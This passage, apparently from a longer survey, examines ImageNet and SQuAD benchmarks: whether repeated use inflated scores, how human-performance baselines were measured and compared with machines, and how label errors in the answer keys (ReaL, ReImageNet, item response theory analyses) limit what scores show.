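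They then trained nine designs from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to recent ones such as the Vision Transformer. Because they knew which ranking to expect, they might have kept tuning a design that scored lower than expected until it reached its expected rank. To prevent this, they set the same tuning budget for every design in advance. All nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The order of the designs is a solid result, but whether the improvements were also the same size depends on how one measures them. Accuracy rose from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from roughly 40% to 60% on ImageNot. Salaudeen and Hardt compare ratios, and on both datasets the best design is about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet. In percentage points, the gain was 28 on ImageNet and 20 on ImageNot. The error rate fell by about two thirds on ImageNet but only one third on ImageNot, though this comparison probably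 exaggerates the difference because wrong labels limit the highest possible score on ImageNot.

Unchecked labels can rank systems reliably because wrong labels lower every system's score but rarely favour one design over another. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* also reports a proof that, with unreliable labellers, a benchmark meant for ranking does best with a single label per item.

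Both retraining studies are good evidence that the methods that won on the benchmarks deserved to win, but not about what the benchmarks led researchers to discard. Researchers had originally tested all 20 of Liu and colleagues' methods on SQuAD, and Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that had become popular, usually because they did well on ImageNet. A design that did poorly on ImageNet but excelled on other images would probably have been abandoned early, so it would not be in the sample.

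### What would settle the question

Every replication has to separate overfitting from differences between the old and new data. Recht and colleagues describe a design that avoids this problem, in which a benchmark's makers collect twice as much test data as they need, split it at random, and withhold one half for several years. Any later difference between a model's scores on the two halves, beyond chance, would be due to adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues knew of no such data for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

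ImageNet's competition test set could help show whether repeated use of the validation set has inflated scores. The two sets differ only by chance, and laboratories have used the test set far less because its labels are secret. Someone could run the record systems on both sets and compare. At 90% accuracy, chance produces a difference of up to about 0.3 points between the validation set's 50,000 images and the test set's 100,000, so the comparison would reveal inflation of half a point or more.

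The newest systems most need such a check. The best system in Recht and colleagues' experiment scored 82.9% on the old images, eight points below the 91.1% reached by February 2023, and the later gains came largely from pretraining on outside images. The gap is smaller for SQuAD, where the systems checked included XLNet, whose F1 was within a point of the final record. Hiding the labels may also not be enough for systems that learn from huge web collections, because they may have already seen the pictures. The photographs in ImageNet's test set have been available for download for years, and those in ImageNetV2 since 2019. A clean test for these systems would need photographs that have never been online and that were collected and split before the systems being tested were built.

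## Whether machines passed human performance

In 2015 a neural network's ImageNet error fell below that of one trained annotator, and by March 2019 systems had passed the published human scores on both versions of SQuAD. The way human performance was measured makes these results weaker than they seem. On ImageNet, five people who later trained for longer than that annotator did clearly better than the 2015 networks. SQuAD's human score measures how often crowd workers highlight the same words, so it falls when two people highlight different words for the same correct answer.

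### The two people behind ImageNet's 5.1%

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page where people could take the ImageNet test. It showed one photograph next to a list of the 1,000 classes, with similar classes close together and 13 example pictures for each class. The person picked five classes, as a system does. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which classes were on the list and so never considered the right one. The team therefore relied on two annotators who practised first.

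The first annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, with an error of 5.1%. Later papers and charts call this figure human performance on ImageNet. The second annotator practised on 100 images and labelled 258, with an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right class. If the field had adopted the second annotator's score, machines would have passed "human performance" in 2013, when Clarifai won with an error of 11.7%.

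The two annotators labeled 204 of the same images. Both were right on 174, only the first on 19, only the second on 6, and neither on 5 (2.4%). GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, missed 4.9% of the same images. This comparison favors the annotators, because the pair had ten guesses per image and GoogLeNet had five. Still, the two were rarely wrong on the same image, so a group of people could probably do better than either of them alone.

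Even the first annotator's own error rate is uncertain, because 1,500 images is a small sample. The standard error is

√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0057

or 0.57 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4.0% to 6.2%. The interval covers only luck in the choice of images. It doesn't cover differences between people, which are much larger, as the second annotator's 12.0% shows.

The first annotator beat GoogLeNet, which had an error of 6.8% on the same 1,500 images. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.022 that a lead at least this large would arise by chance. Their test did not account for both having labelled the same images. The published counts imply that GoogLeNet alone failed on 72 images and the annotator alone on 46. If the two were equally good, the probability of a split at least this favourable to the annotator would be about 0.01.

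The team also sorted the mistakes by cause. The table leaves out the rarer causes.

| Main cause of the mistake | First annotator (76 mistakes) | GoogLeNet (102 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Overlooking the right class | 18 | – |
| Too few example pictures of the class | 4 | – |
| Several objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
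| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other likeness | 0 | 6 |

Similar scores can thus reflect very different abilities. GoogLeNet was better at telling dogs apart, while the person was better at spotting an ant on a stem or recognising a plush toy. Some of the person's mistakes had little to do with eyesight. Without the 18 cases where the person overlooked a class, the error would have been 3.9%. Without the confusions of breeds and species as well, it would have been 2.0%, lower than any winning score in the competition's history. But the breed and species errors should still count, because telling a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier is a real skill and the network was better at it.

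### The announcement of 2015

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94%, the first below the annotator's 5.1%. The difference of 0.16 points would be two or three images out of 1,500. The competition's server scored the system on all 100,000 test images, and nobody compared it with the annotator on the same images. Since 4.94% is well inside the annotator's interval of 4.0% to 6.2%, the result is good evidence that the system was about as accurate as this annotator, but not that it was more accurate.

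Kaiming He and colleagues compared six combined networks with one human annotator. Their best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation set, still above the human figure. December 2015 is a safer date for machines passing human performance, because ResNet's winning error of 3.57% is below the whole interval around the human figure, and even a single ResNet had a lower error than the annotator.

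Kaiming He and colleagues subtitled their paper "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", but they cautioned in the text that their result on this dataset did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Their system could name a coucal (a bird) and a komondor (a dog), which most people could not. Yet it missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants, even with five guesses. They added that machines still made obvious errors on everyday categories in cases that are trivial for people.

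### How untrained people do

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) adds a rough estimate of how beginners perform. Five people, all staff of the research group or their friends, took the test on the same kind of web page with no time limit. Their top-5 accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. They were not a random sample, and each decided how patient to be.

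AI Impacts used these scores to estimate how long AI took to cross the human range. AI took over 14 years to reach the median for untrained people, which AlexNet passed in 2012, and another three to reach the trained annotator's level in 2015. By 2020, systems had been above that level for five years and were still improving, though more slowly. The three-year figure is the most reliable of these estimates. The 14-year figure counts from 1998 and LeNet, an early convolutional network, 11 years before ImageNet existed. Counting from the first ImageNet contest, AI took two years to reach the untrained median.

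The range of the five beginners' scores is at least as informative as the median. The weakest beginner did about as well as the winning system of 2011, and the strongest did slightly better than the winner of 2013. Machines therefore took about three years to pass all five. A chart with one horizontal line for "human performance" hides this range and makes a gradual overtaking look like a single event.

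### Five people with months of practice

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a much more thorough comparison. The group included the makers of ImageNetV2, the set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's procedure. Five of the researchers took the test themselves because they could not expect anyone else to spend the time it required.

The training was designed to prevent the mistakes Russakovsky and colleagues had found. For about two months, the five labellers practised on images that would not be in the test, with special exercises on dogs, monkeys, insects and other groups in which species look alike. They also wrote a guide to 431 of the classes, which they could consult during the test along with 100 example pictures per class instead of 13. Each person then labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2,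 shuffled together. The median time was 36 hours per person, spread over four weeks.

The scoring also differed. People and systems gave one answer per image, which counted as correct if it matched any label the reviewers had judged to fit the picture. This measure, multi-label accuracy, is stricter than top-5 accuracy and more lenient than top-1. The table gives multi-label accuracy in percent for the five people and three of the systems. FixRes, the best system in the comparison, had learned from a billion Instagram images. The object classes are the 590 that are not animals or other organisms.

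| | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNetV2, all classes | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
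| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

All five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the systems of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. Those systems therefore did not surpass better-prepared people under a scoring rule that allows one guess.

By early 2020 the best system was about level with the five people tested on ImageNet's own images. It beat two of them and lost to three. Shankar and colleagues found that the lead of the top scorer, person E, over the system was statistically significant (p = 0.037). This is weaker evidence than it looks because they singled out person E after seeing the scores, and the best of five people will usually have had some luck.

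The people's lead is much clearer on objects. All five beat every system in the table, and the best person made about one mistake per hundred images, compared with five for FixRes. The ten images that all five people got wrong were all of animals, nine dogs and a monkey. Of the 27 images that all 72 systems in the study got wrong, 19 showed objects, including a cup and a nail. People also seemed to know when an image was hard for them. All five scored above 97% on the images they typically labelled within a minute, which made up about three quarters of the total.

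People and systems differed even more on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. No person's score changed by more than a point, while FixRes lost almost six. Person A scored below AdvProp on the old images and almost three points above it on the new ones, so people's scores didn't hold steady just because they were near the top of the scale, where there is little to lose. Engstrom and colleagues had traced much of the systems' drop to photographs that fewer crowd workers recognised as members of their class, but trained people with time to look evidently had no trouble with these.

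There are two reasons for caution. Three of the five people, A, B and C, had already seen the test images while helping to decide which labels were correct. They avoided the data for six months to forget the images. D and E had never seen the images and still scored above FixRes, so memory can't explain the main result. The second problem is harder to remove, because all five had worked out together how to tell confusing classes apart and then reviewed the final answer key. Where a label was a matter of judgement, the key probably leaned towards their shared view. They tried to limit this by keeping their own test answers hidden during the review and mixing in answers from systems.

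The top-1 record has risen since then, so newer systems may well have passed person E on ImageNet's original images. The record doesn't show whether they have also caught up on objects and on new photographs.

### What SQuAD's human score measures

Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance on SQuAD without testing a separate group of people. They treated the second crowd answer to each question as the human attempt and scored it against the others. On the version 1.0 test set, this gave an exact match (EM) of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8. For version 1.1, Stanford's leaderboard lists human scores of 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1.

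The recommended pace for the workers who gave these answers was five questions in two minutes. Most mismatches were over which words to include, as in the "monsoon trough" example, and the scores by type of answer reflect this. On the validation set, people had an F1 of 95.4 when the answer was a person's name, which has a clear start and end, but only 82.4 when it was a verb phrase.

Systems have two advantages under this procedure. A system's answer can match any of the reference answers, while the human answer is itself one of them and can match only the others. A system can also learn from the training questions which of several phrasings workers tend to choose.

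An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 70% of careful readers would highlight one phrase and 30% a slightly longer one, and both are right. The chance that one reader exactly matches at least one of two others is

0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.79

A system that always gives the more common phrase, scored against three readers, matches with probability

1 − 0.3³ = 0.97

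The system leads by 18 points even though neither the system nor the readers made a comprehension error. Many SQuAD questions leave less room for disagreement, so the effect on the average must be smaller. But it puts people at a disadvantage on every question with more than one good phrasing, most of all under exact match.

In *NewsQA*, a paper about a similar dataset built from CNN articles, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) had four English speakers answer 1,000 SQuAD validation questions and scored them against the crowd workers' answers. The four had an F1 of 80.7 and an EM of 65.0, compared with 90.5 and 80.3 for the crowd workers on the full validation set. The scoring was probably a little harsher, since the researchers' own system scored about two points of F1 lower on these questions than on the full set.

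The researchers in Miller and colleagues' study were at the other extreme, with an F1 of 95.1 after practising. Human F1 on the first SQuAD therefore varies by more than 14 points depending on who is tested and how, and the date when machines passed human performance depends on which human score is used.

| Who answered, and on which questions | EM | F1 | When the best system reached that F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
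| Four English speakers, 1,000 validation questions (Trischler and colleagues) | 65.0 | 80.7 | by March 2017 |
| Crowd workers, test set of version 1.0 | 77.0 | 86.8 | November 2017 |
| Crowd workers, validation set of version 1.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | by September 2018 |
| Crowd workers, test set of version 1.1 | 82.3 | 91.2 | September 2018 |
| Researchers after practice, validation questions (Miller and colleagues) | – | 95.1 | May 2019 |

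Machines "passed humans" on this test sometime between early 2017 and mid-2019, depending on which humans they are compared with. The dates are approximate because the people and the systems answered different sets of questions.

For SQuAD 2.0, Stanford instead collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority answer as the human one, which gave an EM of 86.8 and an F1 of 89.5. A majority vote removes individual slips, so this baseline is closer to the performance of a group than of one person. It is also less sensitive to phrasing, because about half the questions have no answer, and two people who both abstain on a question agree perfectly. The systems' lead on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore harder to dismiss than on the first version.

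### January 2018

The best-known claim about machine reading depended on the difference between exact match (EM) and F1. In mid-January 2018, Microsoft and Alibaba each announced that their systems had reached or passed human performance on SQuAD. Microsoft's system beat the human EM score by only 33 questions and Alibaba's by 13, margins that could easily be luck.

People still scored almost three points higher than Microsoft's system on F1. Their answers matched a reference answer word for word less often than the systems' answers did, but overlapped more with the references on average. One would expect this if people disagreed about where answers begin and end, while systems more often picked the wrong place in the text. A claim that a system had beaten people at reading should at least have held on both exact match and F1.

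Microsoft and Alibaba described their results differently. Microsoft wrote in a headline that its AI could answer questions about a document "as well as a person", and later spoke of parity with human performance on the SQuAD task, which is a fair description. In *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, the company's chief scientist for language processing called the result a "milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

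Much of the press went further. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story, said the system had answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is training material. Another headline warned that robots that read better than humans were "putting millions of jobs at risk". The trade press was sometimes more careful. *AI Software Outperforms Humans on Reading Comprehension Test* (Feldman, 2018) called the margin slim.

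Researchers objected within days, including two of SQuAD's makers. The Verge, in an article reproduced on downes.ca, quoted Percy Liang as saying that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder", because they ask why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, pointed out that SQuAD's makers had collected the human answers to check the quality of the dataset, not to measure how well people can read. Pranav Rajpurkar, SQuAD's lead author, defended the achievement in more limited terms, saying that before SQuAD nobody could have been sure that computers would ever match people even on factual questions about Wikipedia.

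The British fact-checking charity Full Fact rejected the claim in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018). When asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker had answered "Edinburgh" and two others "Scottish Parliament building". This disagreement lowered the human score, although the fault was in the question. The charity also calculated that workers had about 24 seconds and earned six cents per question.

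Some of the criticism was inaccurate too. The Next Web wrote that the AI could search all of Wikipedia while people read a single entry, but systems and people worked from the same paragraph. The site also quoted a more precise objection from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who said the test shows that machines can highlight relevant passages, not that they understand them.

### Later claims of superhuman language understanding

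As scores kept rising, phrasing and luck became less plausible as the whole explanation for the systems' lead over people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best systems beat people on exact match by 8.3 points on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 points on 2.0. On the more lenient F1, the lead on version 1.1 is only about 4.5 points, so part of the 8.3-point lead probably reflects the systems' skill at guessing which words the workers would highlight.

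Declerck and colleagues found similar problems in SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which systems had also outscored people. On most of the tasks, its makers tested people on 100 questions, which for one task was 3% of the number given to the systems. Some human baselines came from a majority vote and others from an average of individuals. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for one task it was not recorded. On that task, which only requires judging answers true or false, people were wrong 18% of the time. Those errors seem more likely to come from carelessness or bad questions than from poor reading ability.

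"What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?" concludes that there is no real evidence that language models are superhuman at understanding language, but also that nobody can claim people are still better without experiments under fair conditions. This position is sensible for 2023, but the paper's list of problems is somewhat one-sided, with more attention to those that favor machines. Majority voting among annotators, for instance, raises the human score. Hurried, poorly paid annotators are also the right comparison for someone deciding whether to replace them with software.

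### What a fair comparison would require

People and systems should answer the same questions, and the analysis should compare them question by question. Even then, the test has to be large. On about 8% of images, either GoogLeNet or the first ImageNet annotator was right, but not both. At that rate, a test needs roughly 6,200 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point. At a minute per image, that is more than 100 hours of work for each person. Detecting a difference of 0.16 points, the margin announced in 2015, would take about 240,000 images, more than the whole ImageNet test set.

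A human baseline should include enough people to show how much individuals vary, and the published version should say who they were, how they trained and what they were paid. Declerck and colleagues also recommend publishing each person's answers, so that others can recalculate the human score under a different rule. A single network should be compared with a single person, and an ensemble with a group that has to agree on one answer.

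A fair comparison has to score people and machines the same way. On SQuAD, each answer should be checked against the same number of reference answers from other readers, whether a person or a system gave it. If an answer matches none of them, a judge who doesn't know its source could decide whether it is right. Shankar and colleagues did something similar for images by mixing human and machine labels in their final review.

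The hardest choice in comparing people with machines is how much to let each prepare. A system fine-tuned on ImageNet or SQuAD has learned the labellers' habits from a huge number of examples, while most of the people behind the human scores had a page of instructions. One solution is to let people practise, as Shankar's and Miller's groups did. Another is to test systems that have had no training on the benchmark. Declerck and colleagues cite an early version of ChatGPT that did about 20% worse on SQuAD 2.0 than the best specialised systems, but they set the result aside because it was so far below the human level. However, unfamiliar conventions can make a general-purpose model look worse than it is, just as they can for a competent human reader.

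## How errors in the answer keys limit what a score can show

About 12% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, according to the most thorough check so far. A system that named only things present in each photograph could match at most about 88% of the labels. The best published systems score above 91%, so they must have given some of the same wrong answers as the labellers. SQuAD has faulty answers too, but nobody has rechecked them as thoroughly.

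### Why a flawless system would score below 100%

A flawless system can lose a point because the recorded label is wrong, or because it is only one of several that fit. Suppose a system recognises every object but knows nothing about how the labels came about, so it picks at random among the k_i labels that fit image i. Let v_i be 1 if the recorded label is among them and 0 if it is not. Over N images, the system's expected accuracy is

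ceiling = (1/N) × Σ_i v_i / k_i

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) calculated such ceilings for single classes, using only images whose recorded label fits. The ceiling for "desktop computer" was 30%, because most of the photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, each of which is a separate class. Noisy Student, the record system of November 2019, scored 71% on that class, and even VGG-16, a network from 2014, scored 60%.

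A system can beat this ceiling only if it predicts which of the fitting labels the ImageNet team recorded. That label came from the search term that found the photograph, and a search for "desktop computer" probably returns slightly different pictures from a search for "monitor". The training images came from the same kind of search, so a network can learn these differences and raise its score without giving people more useful information about what is in a picture.

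A system can match a wrong label only by making the same mistake as the labellers. It may have learned the mistake from the training images, or the two categories may look alike. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) traces many errors to the original labelling procedure, in which workers confirmed or rejected one label without seeing any alternatives. Many photographs in the "tiger cat" class show tigers, although "tiger" is a separate class. The validation images labelled "canoe" all show kayaks.

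### Smaller gains on new labels

Beyer and colleagues at Google relabelled ImageNet's validation set in 2020. They had 19 networks propose labels, then chose six that together proposed 97% of the correct labels on 256 images labelled by five vision experts. The team kept the recorded label where all six networks agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for human review. Five raters judged each candidate label, and the team combined their answers using a statistical method that allowed for each rater's error rate.

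The new labels, called ReaL for "reassessed labels", number 57,553 and cover 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no labels left. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of the image's ReaL labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Original labels | ReaL labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36 | 62.88 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.24 | 84.79 |
| NASNet | 82.60 | 87.56 |
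| BiT-L | 87.55 | 90.54 |
| Noisy Student | 88.38 | 90.55 |
| The original labels, scored as if they were a system's answers | 100 | 90.02 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-152, accuracy rose by 22 points on both the original and the new labels. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, it rose by 10.1 points on the original labels but only 5.8 on the new ones. Among the weaker half of the systems tested, a one-point gain on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with 0.51 points among the stronger half.

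Some of this slowdown occurs because scores on the new labels are higher and have less room to rise. Measured by the share of errors removed, the last step still shows less progress on the new labels, but the difference is much smaller than the two slopes suggest. Noisy Student made 47% fewer errors than ResNet-152 on the original labels and 38% fewer on the new ones.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence that networks learn the labellers' habits. When Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for ten times as long as usual, its accuracy on the original labels hardly changed (76.0% and 75.9%), but its ReaL accuracy fell by 0.9 points. After they removed the tenth of the training images whose labels BiT-L disagreed with, longer training raised both scores.

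### Rankings on images with wrong labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for errors with a method called confident learning, which flags an image when a trained network assigns the recorded label a much lower probability than some other label. Using a ResNet-50, the method flagged 5,440 ImageNet validation images. For each one, five crowd workers chose the recorded label, the network's label, both or neither. On 2,916 images, 5.8% of the set, fewer than three of the five chose the recorded label.

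This method finds only the errors that the network flags. After experts also checked a sample of unflagged images, Northcutt and colleagues put the true error rate closer to 20%. That figure includes images that both labels fit. Without those images, their numbers imply that roughly 9% of the labels are wrong.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 networks on the whole set. But on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a replacement label, NASNet fell from first to 29th. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. NASNet had matched the wrong labels most often, as one would expect if larger networks learn labelling habits more completely.

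The size of the reversal is probably exaggerated. A ResNet-50 had picked out these images and supplied the replacement labels, so networks that answer much like ResNet-50 had an advantage, and ResNet-50 came second. Such images made up only 2.9% of the test, and the test would have to be much noisier, with a share of about 9%, before ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 overall. For ImageNet as it stands, the finding supports Hardt's view that benchmarks rank systems reliably.

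### What the best systems still got wrong

Crowd workers are poor judges of difficult cases, so in *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) themselves reviewed the mistakes of a large Vision Transformer with a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. They used the 20,000 validation images that Shankar and colleagues had checked for additional acceptable labels, and about a fifth of those images had them. The model appeared to have made 676 mistakes on the 20,000 images.

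A panel of five researchers decided that 298 of the system's recorded mistakes, or 44%, were not clear mistakes, because the system's answer was right, the case was unclear, or the label was at fault. One photograph labelled "dough" showed an unbaked bagel, so the system's answer of "bagel" was reasonable. In another, the system had answered "taxi" for a yellow car that had no obvious sign of being a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found that the system was right.

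Of the system's remaining 378 mistakes, 155 (about 41%) were major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, it labeled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". It made major mistakes on 0.8% of the images. The model-soups system, whose top-1 accuracy was 1.4 points higher at 90.9%, made about 89 major mistakes, a drop of more than 40%. By the revised labels, the model-soups system also beat the best of the five people Shankar and colleagues tested overall, though not quite on objects.

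The panel examined only answers that disagreed with the accepted labels, so it could not find images on which a system had matched a wrong label. Its review could therefore raise a system's score but could hardly lower it. Vasudevan and colleagues also found inconsistent labels. The training set contains exact copies of 797 validation images, and every copy has a different label from the one in the validation set. A network that had memorised every training label would get all 797 wrong.

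### Labelling all 50,000 images again

By 2024 the corrections disagreed with one another. Of the validation images, 57% had been reviewed by more than one study, but Kisel and colleagues found that labels were identical across studies for only a third of the whole set. Several of the same researchers, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, then labelled the entire set from scratch. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) presents the result as ReImageNet.

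Seven annotators trained by the team worked through groups of related classes. Before labelling a group, they studied its photographs and wrote a working definition of each class. They then drew a box around each object and named it, and could consult suggestions from several AI models. The table compares their labels with the original ones.

| ImageNet classes in the photograph | Original label fits | Original label does not fit |
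|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None | – | 1,886 |

The original label is wrong on 6,036 images, or 12%. A third of the images have several valid labels, and 3.8% have none. A flawless system would match 87.9% of the original labels if it always happened to pick the recorded object. If it picked at random among the valid labels on images with several, it would match at most half of those images and score at most 73%. It might gain up to 3.8 points on the images with no valid label by naming the most similar class.

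Earlier studies found far fewer images with several valid labels, from 11% in Northcutt and colleagues' data to 21.6% in another study, from 2020. In most of these studies, people judged labels that networks had proposed, so an object that no network named was unlikely to get a label. The Prague annotators first labelled every object they could find. They dropped this approach when it became clear that the labels depended on how hard each person looked, since some objects were a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from context. Their final rule was to label what a viewer notices immediately. The 33.3% also includes single objects with two labels, such as a woollen cardigan ("cardigan" and "wool"). The rate therefore depends partly on the labelling rule, and a stricter rule would lower it.

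Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can finish labelling at this scale in one pass, because many problems appear only during the work. They had expected an earlier analysis of ImageNet's faults to give them complete guidelines, but the annotators kept running into new questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror as a face. Each new rule could affect images they had already finished. Annotators also overlook things. When OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with them on a set of difficult images, they accepted its answer about half the time.

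The team is checking the images a second time and expects only minor changes. The annotators are not wildlife experts, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them, so some of the new labels are surely wrong too. The 12% error rate is close to the roughly 9% implied by Northcutt and colleagues' expert review, so a rate of about a tenth is fairly credible.

The Prague team also estimated that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong. They counted the images on which two strong models agreed with each other but not with the label, then subtracted the number they would expect if the models were jointly wrong as often as on ImageNet. If ImageNetV2's photographs are harder, as the replication studies suggest, the models will be jointly wrong more often there, and the estimate is too high.

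### What the last points of the curve are worth

Researchers can use ReImageNet to check how much of the recent progress depended on the original labels. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three classifiers trained on ImageNet. It leaves out images with no valid label. EVA-02 is the highest-ranked classifier in timm, a widely used library of vision models.

| | Original labels | New labels | One class, original label right | One class, original label wrong |
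|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07 | 88.23 | 93.79 | 36.74 |
| Noisy Student | 89.82 | 90.52 | 96.00 | 36.30 |
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | 96.91 | 35.58 |

(The last two columns use the new labels.)

Correcting the labels raises EVA-02's score by only 0.05 points, or 24 images out of 48,114. The model gains about 1,400 images where it was right and the original label was wrong, but it loses at least 1,370 where it had matched a wrong label. Those matches account for a third of all the wrong labels on these images. Some of them are confusions between species that look alike, such as two nearly identical desert snakes. But multimodal models, which developers do not fine-tune on ImageNet's labels, gain five to six points from the correction, so a large part of the matching probably comes from habits EVA-02 learned from those labels.

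Even so, most of the recent improvement remains when models are scored on the new labels. From EfficientNetV2 to EVA-02, accuracy rose by 4.3 points on the original labels and 3.2 on the new ones. From Noisy Student to EVA-02, it rose by 1.5 and 0.9 points. On photographs with a single class and a correct original label, the error rate fell by half, from 6.2% to 3.1%, which labelling mistakes cannot explain. A quarter to two fifths of the last few points probably came from matching the original labels more closely, and the rest from better recognition.

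Top-1 accuracy may even understate progress in one respect, because more accurate models also make less serious errors. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that sorts errors by cause and ran it on 962 models. Missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. Among the remaining errors, models with higher top-1 accuracy had a smaller share that the program could not attribute to a mild cause, such as confusing similar breeds. The program assigns each error the mildest explanation that fits, so it undercounts severe errors, but it does so for every model.

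### Faulty questions in SQuAD

The answer key for a reading test can contain mistakes, which a second or third annotator will usually catch. The test can also include questions on which careful readers disagree. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) cites SQuAD's practice of accepting any of several reference answers as one way to handle such disagreement. This works only to the extent that the workers who supplied the references covered the reasonable answers.

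In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) gave sampled questions to several leading language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In three reading datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, they found problems with up to 30% of the questions. Most of these were open-ended questions whose acceptable answers were hard to list in full. SQuAD 2.0 also has unanswerable questions that make no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker made by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question.

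Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, looked for bad questions in the pattern of systems' answers. They had the answers of 161 systems to all 11,873 validation questions of SQuAD 2.0, and analysed them with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In their fullest one-dimensional version, the probability that system j answers question i correctly is

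p_ij = λ_i / (1 + exp(−γ_i(θ_j − β_i)))

Here θ_j is the system's skill and β_i is the question's difficulty. Feasibility, λ_i, is the highest success rate any system can reach on the question, and a low value suggests that the answer key has no good answer. Discriminability, γ_i, measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. With a difficulty of 0, a feasibility of 1 and a discriminability of 2, a system of skill 1 succeeds 88% of the time and one of skill −1 only 12%. If discriminability is 0.1 instead, the rates are 52% and 48%, and the question is almost no help in identifying the better system.

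With feasibility at 1, the information that a question gives about a system's skill is

I_ij = γ_i² × p_ij × (1 − p_ij)

For the stronger system in the example, this value is 0.42 for the sharp question and 0.0025 for the weak one. It also approaches zero when a system is almost certain to answer correctly, so easy questions add almost nothing to a comparison of the best systems. Rankings based on this model varied less between samples of questions than rankings by average score, particularly when the samples were small.

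When a question's discriminability is negative, weaker systems do better on it than stronger ones, which usually points to a fault in the answer key. The most extreme case was "Why did demand for rentals decrease?", with the answer "demand for higher quality housing increased". Rodriguez and colleagues inspected sixty questions and found that flaws were much more common among those with negative values. However, agreement among the three of them who rated the questions was only 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even experts with plenty of time evidently disagree about which SQuAD questions are bad.

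Almost every system they examined in detail did poorly on the least discriminating questions. The exception was ARSG-BERT, which they classify as overfitted to the validation set. An unusually good score on faulty questions can therefore be a sign that a system has learned the answer key. Researchers now apply the same method to tests of language models, as in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026).

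### What saturation means for each test

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when leading scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. According to Vendrow and colleagues, in practice scores level off at around 90% to 95%, people blame the remaining errors on bad labels, and the field moves on. Bad labels and questions did account for more than half of the failures on most of the 15 benchmarks they cleaned. The other failures were real model errors, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model had a perfect score.

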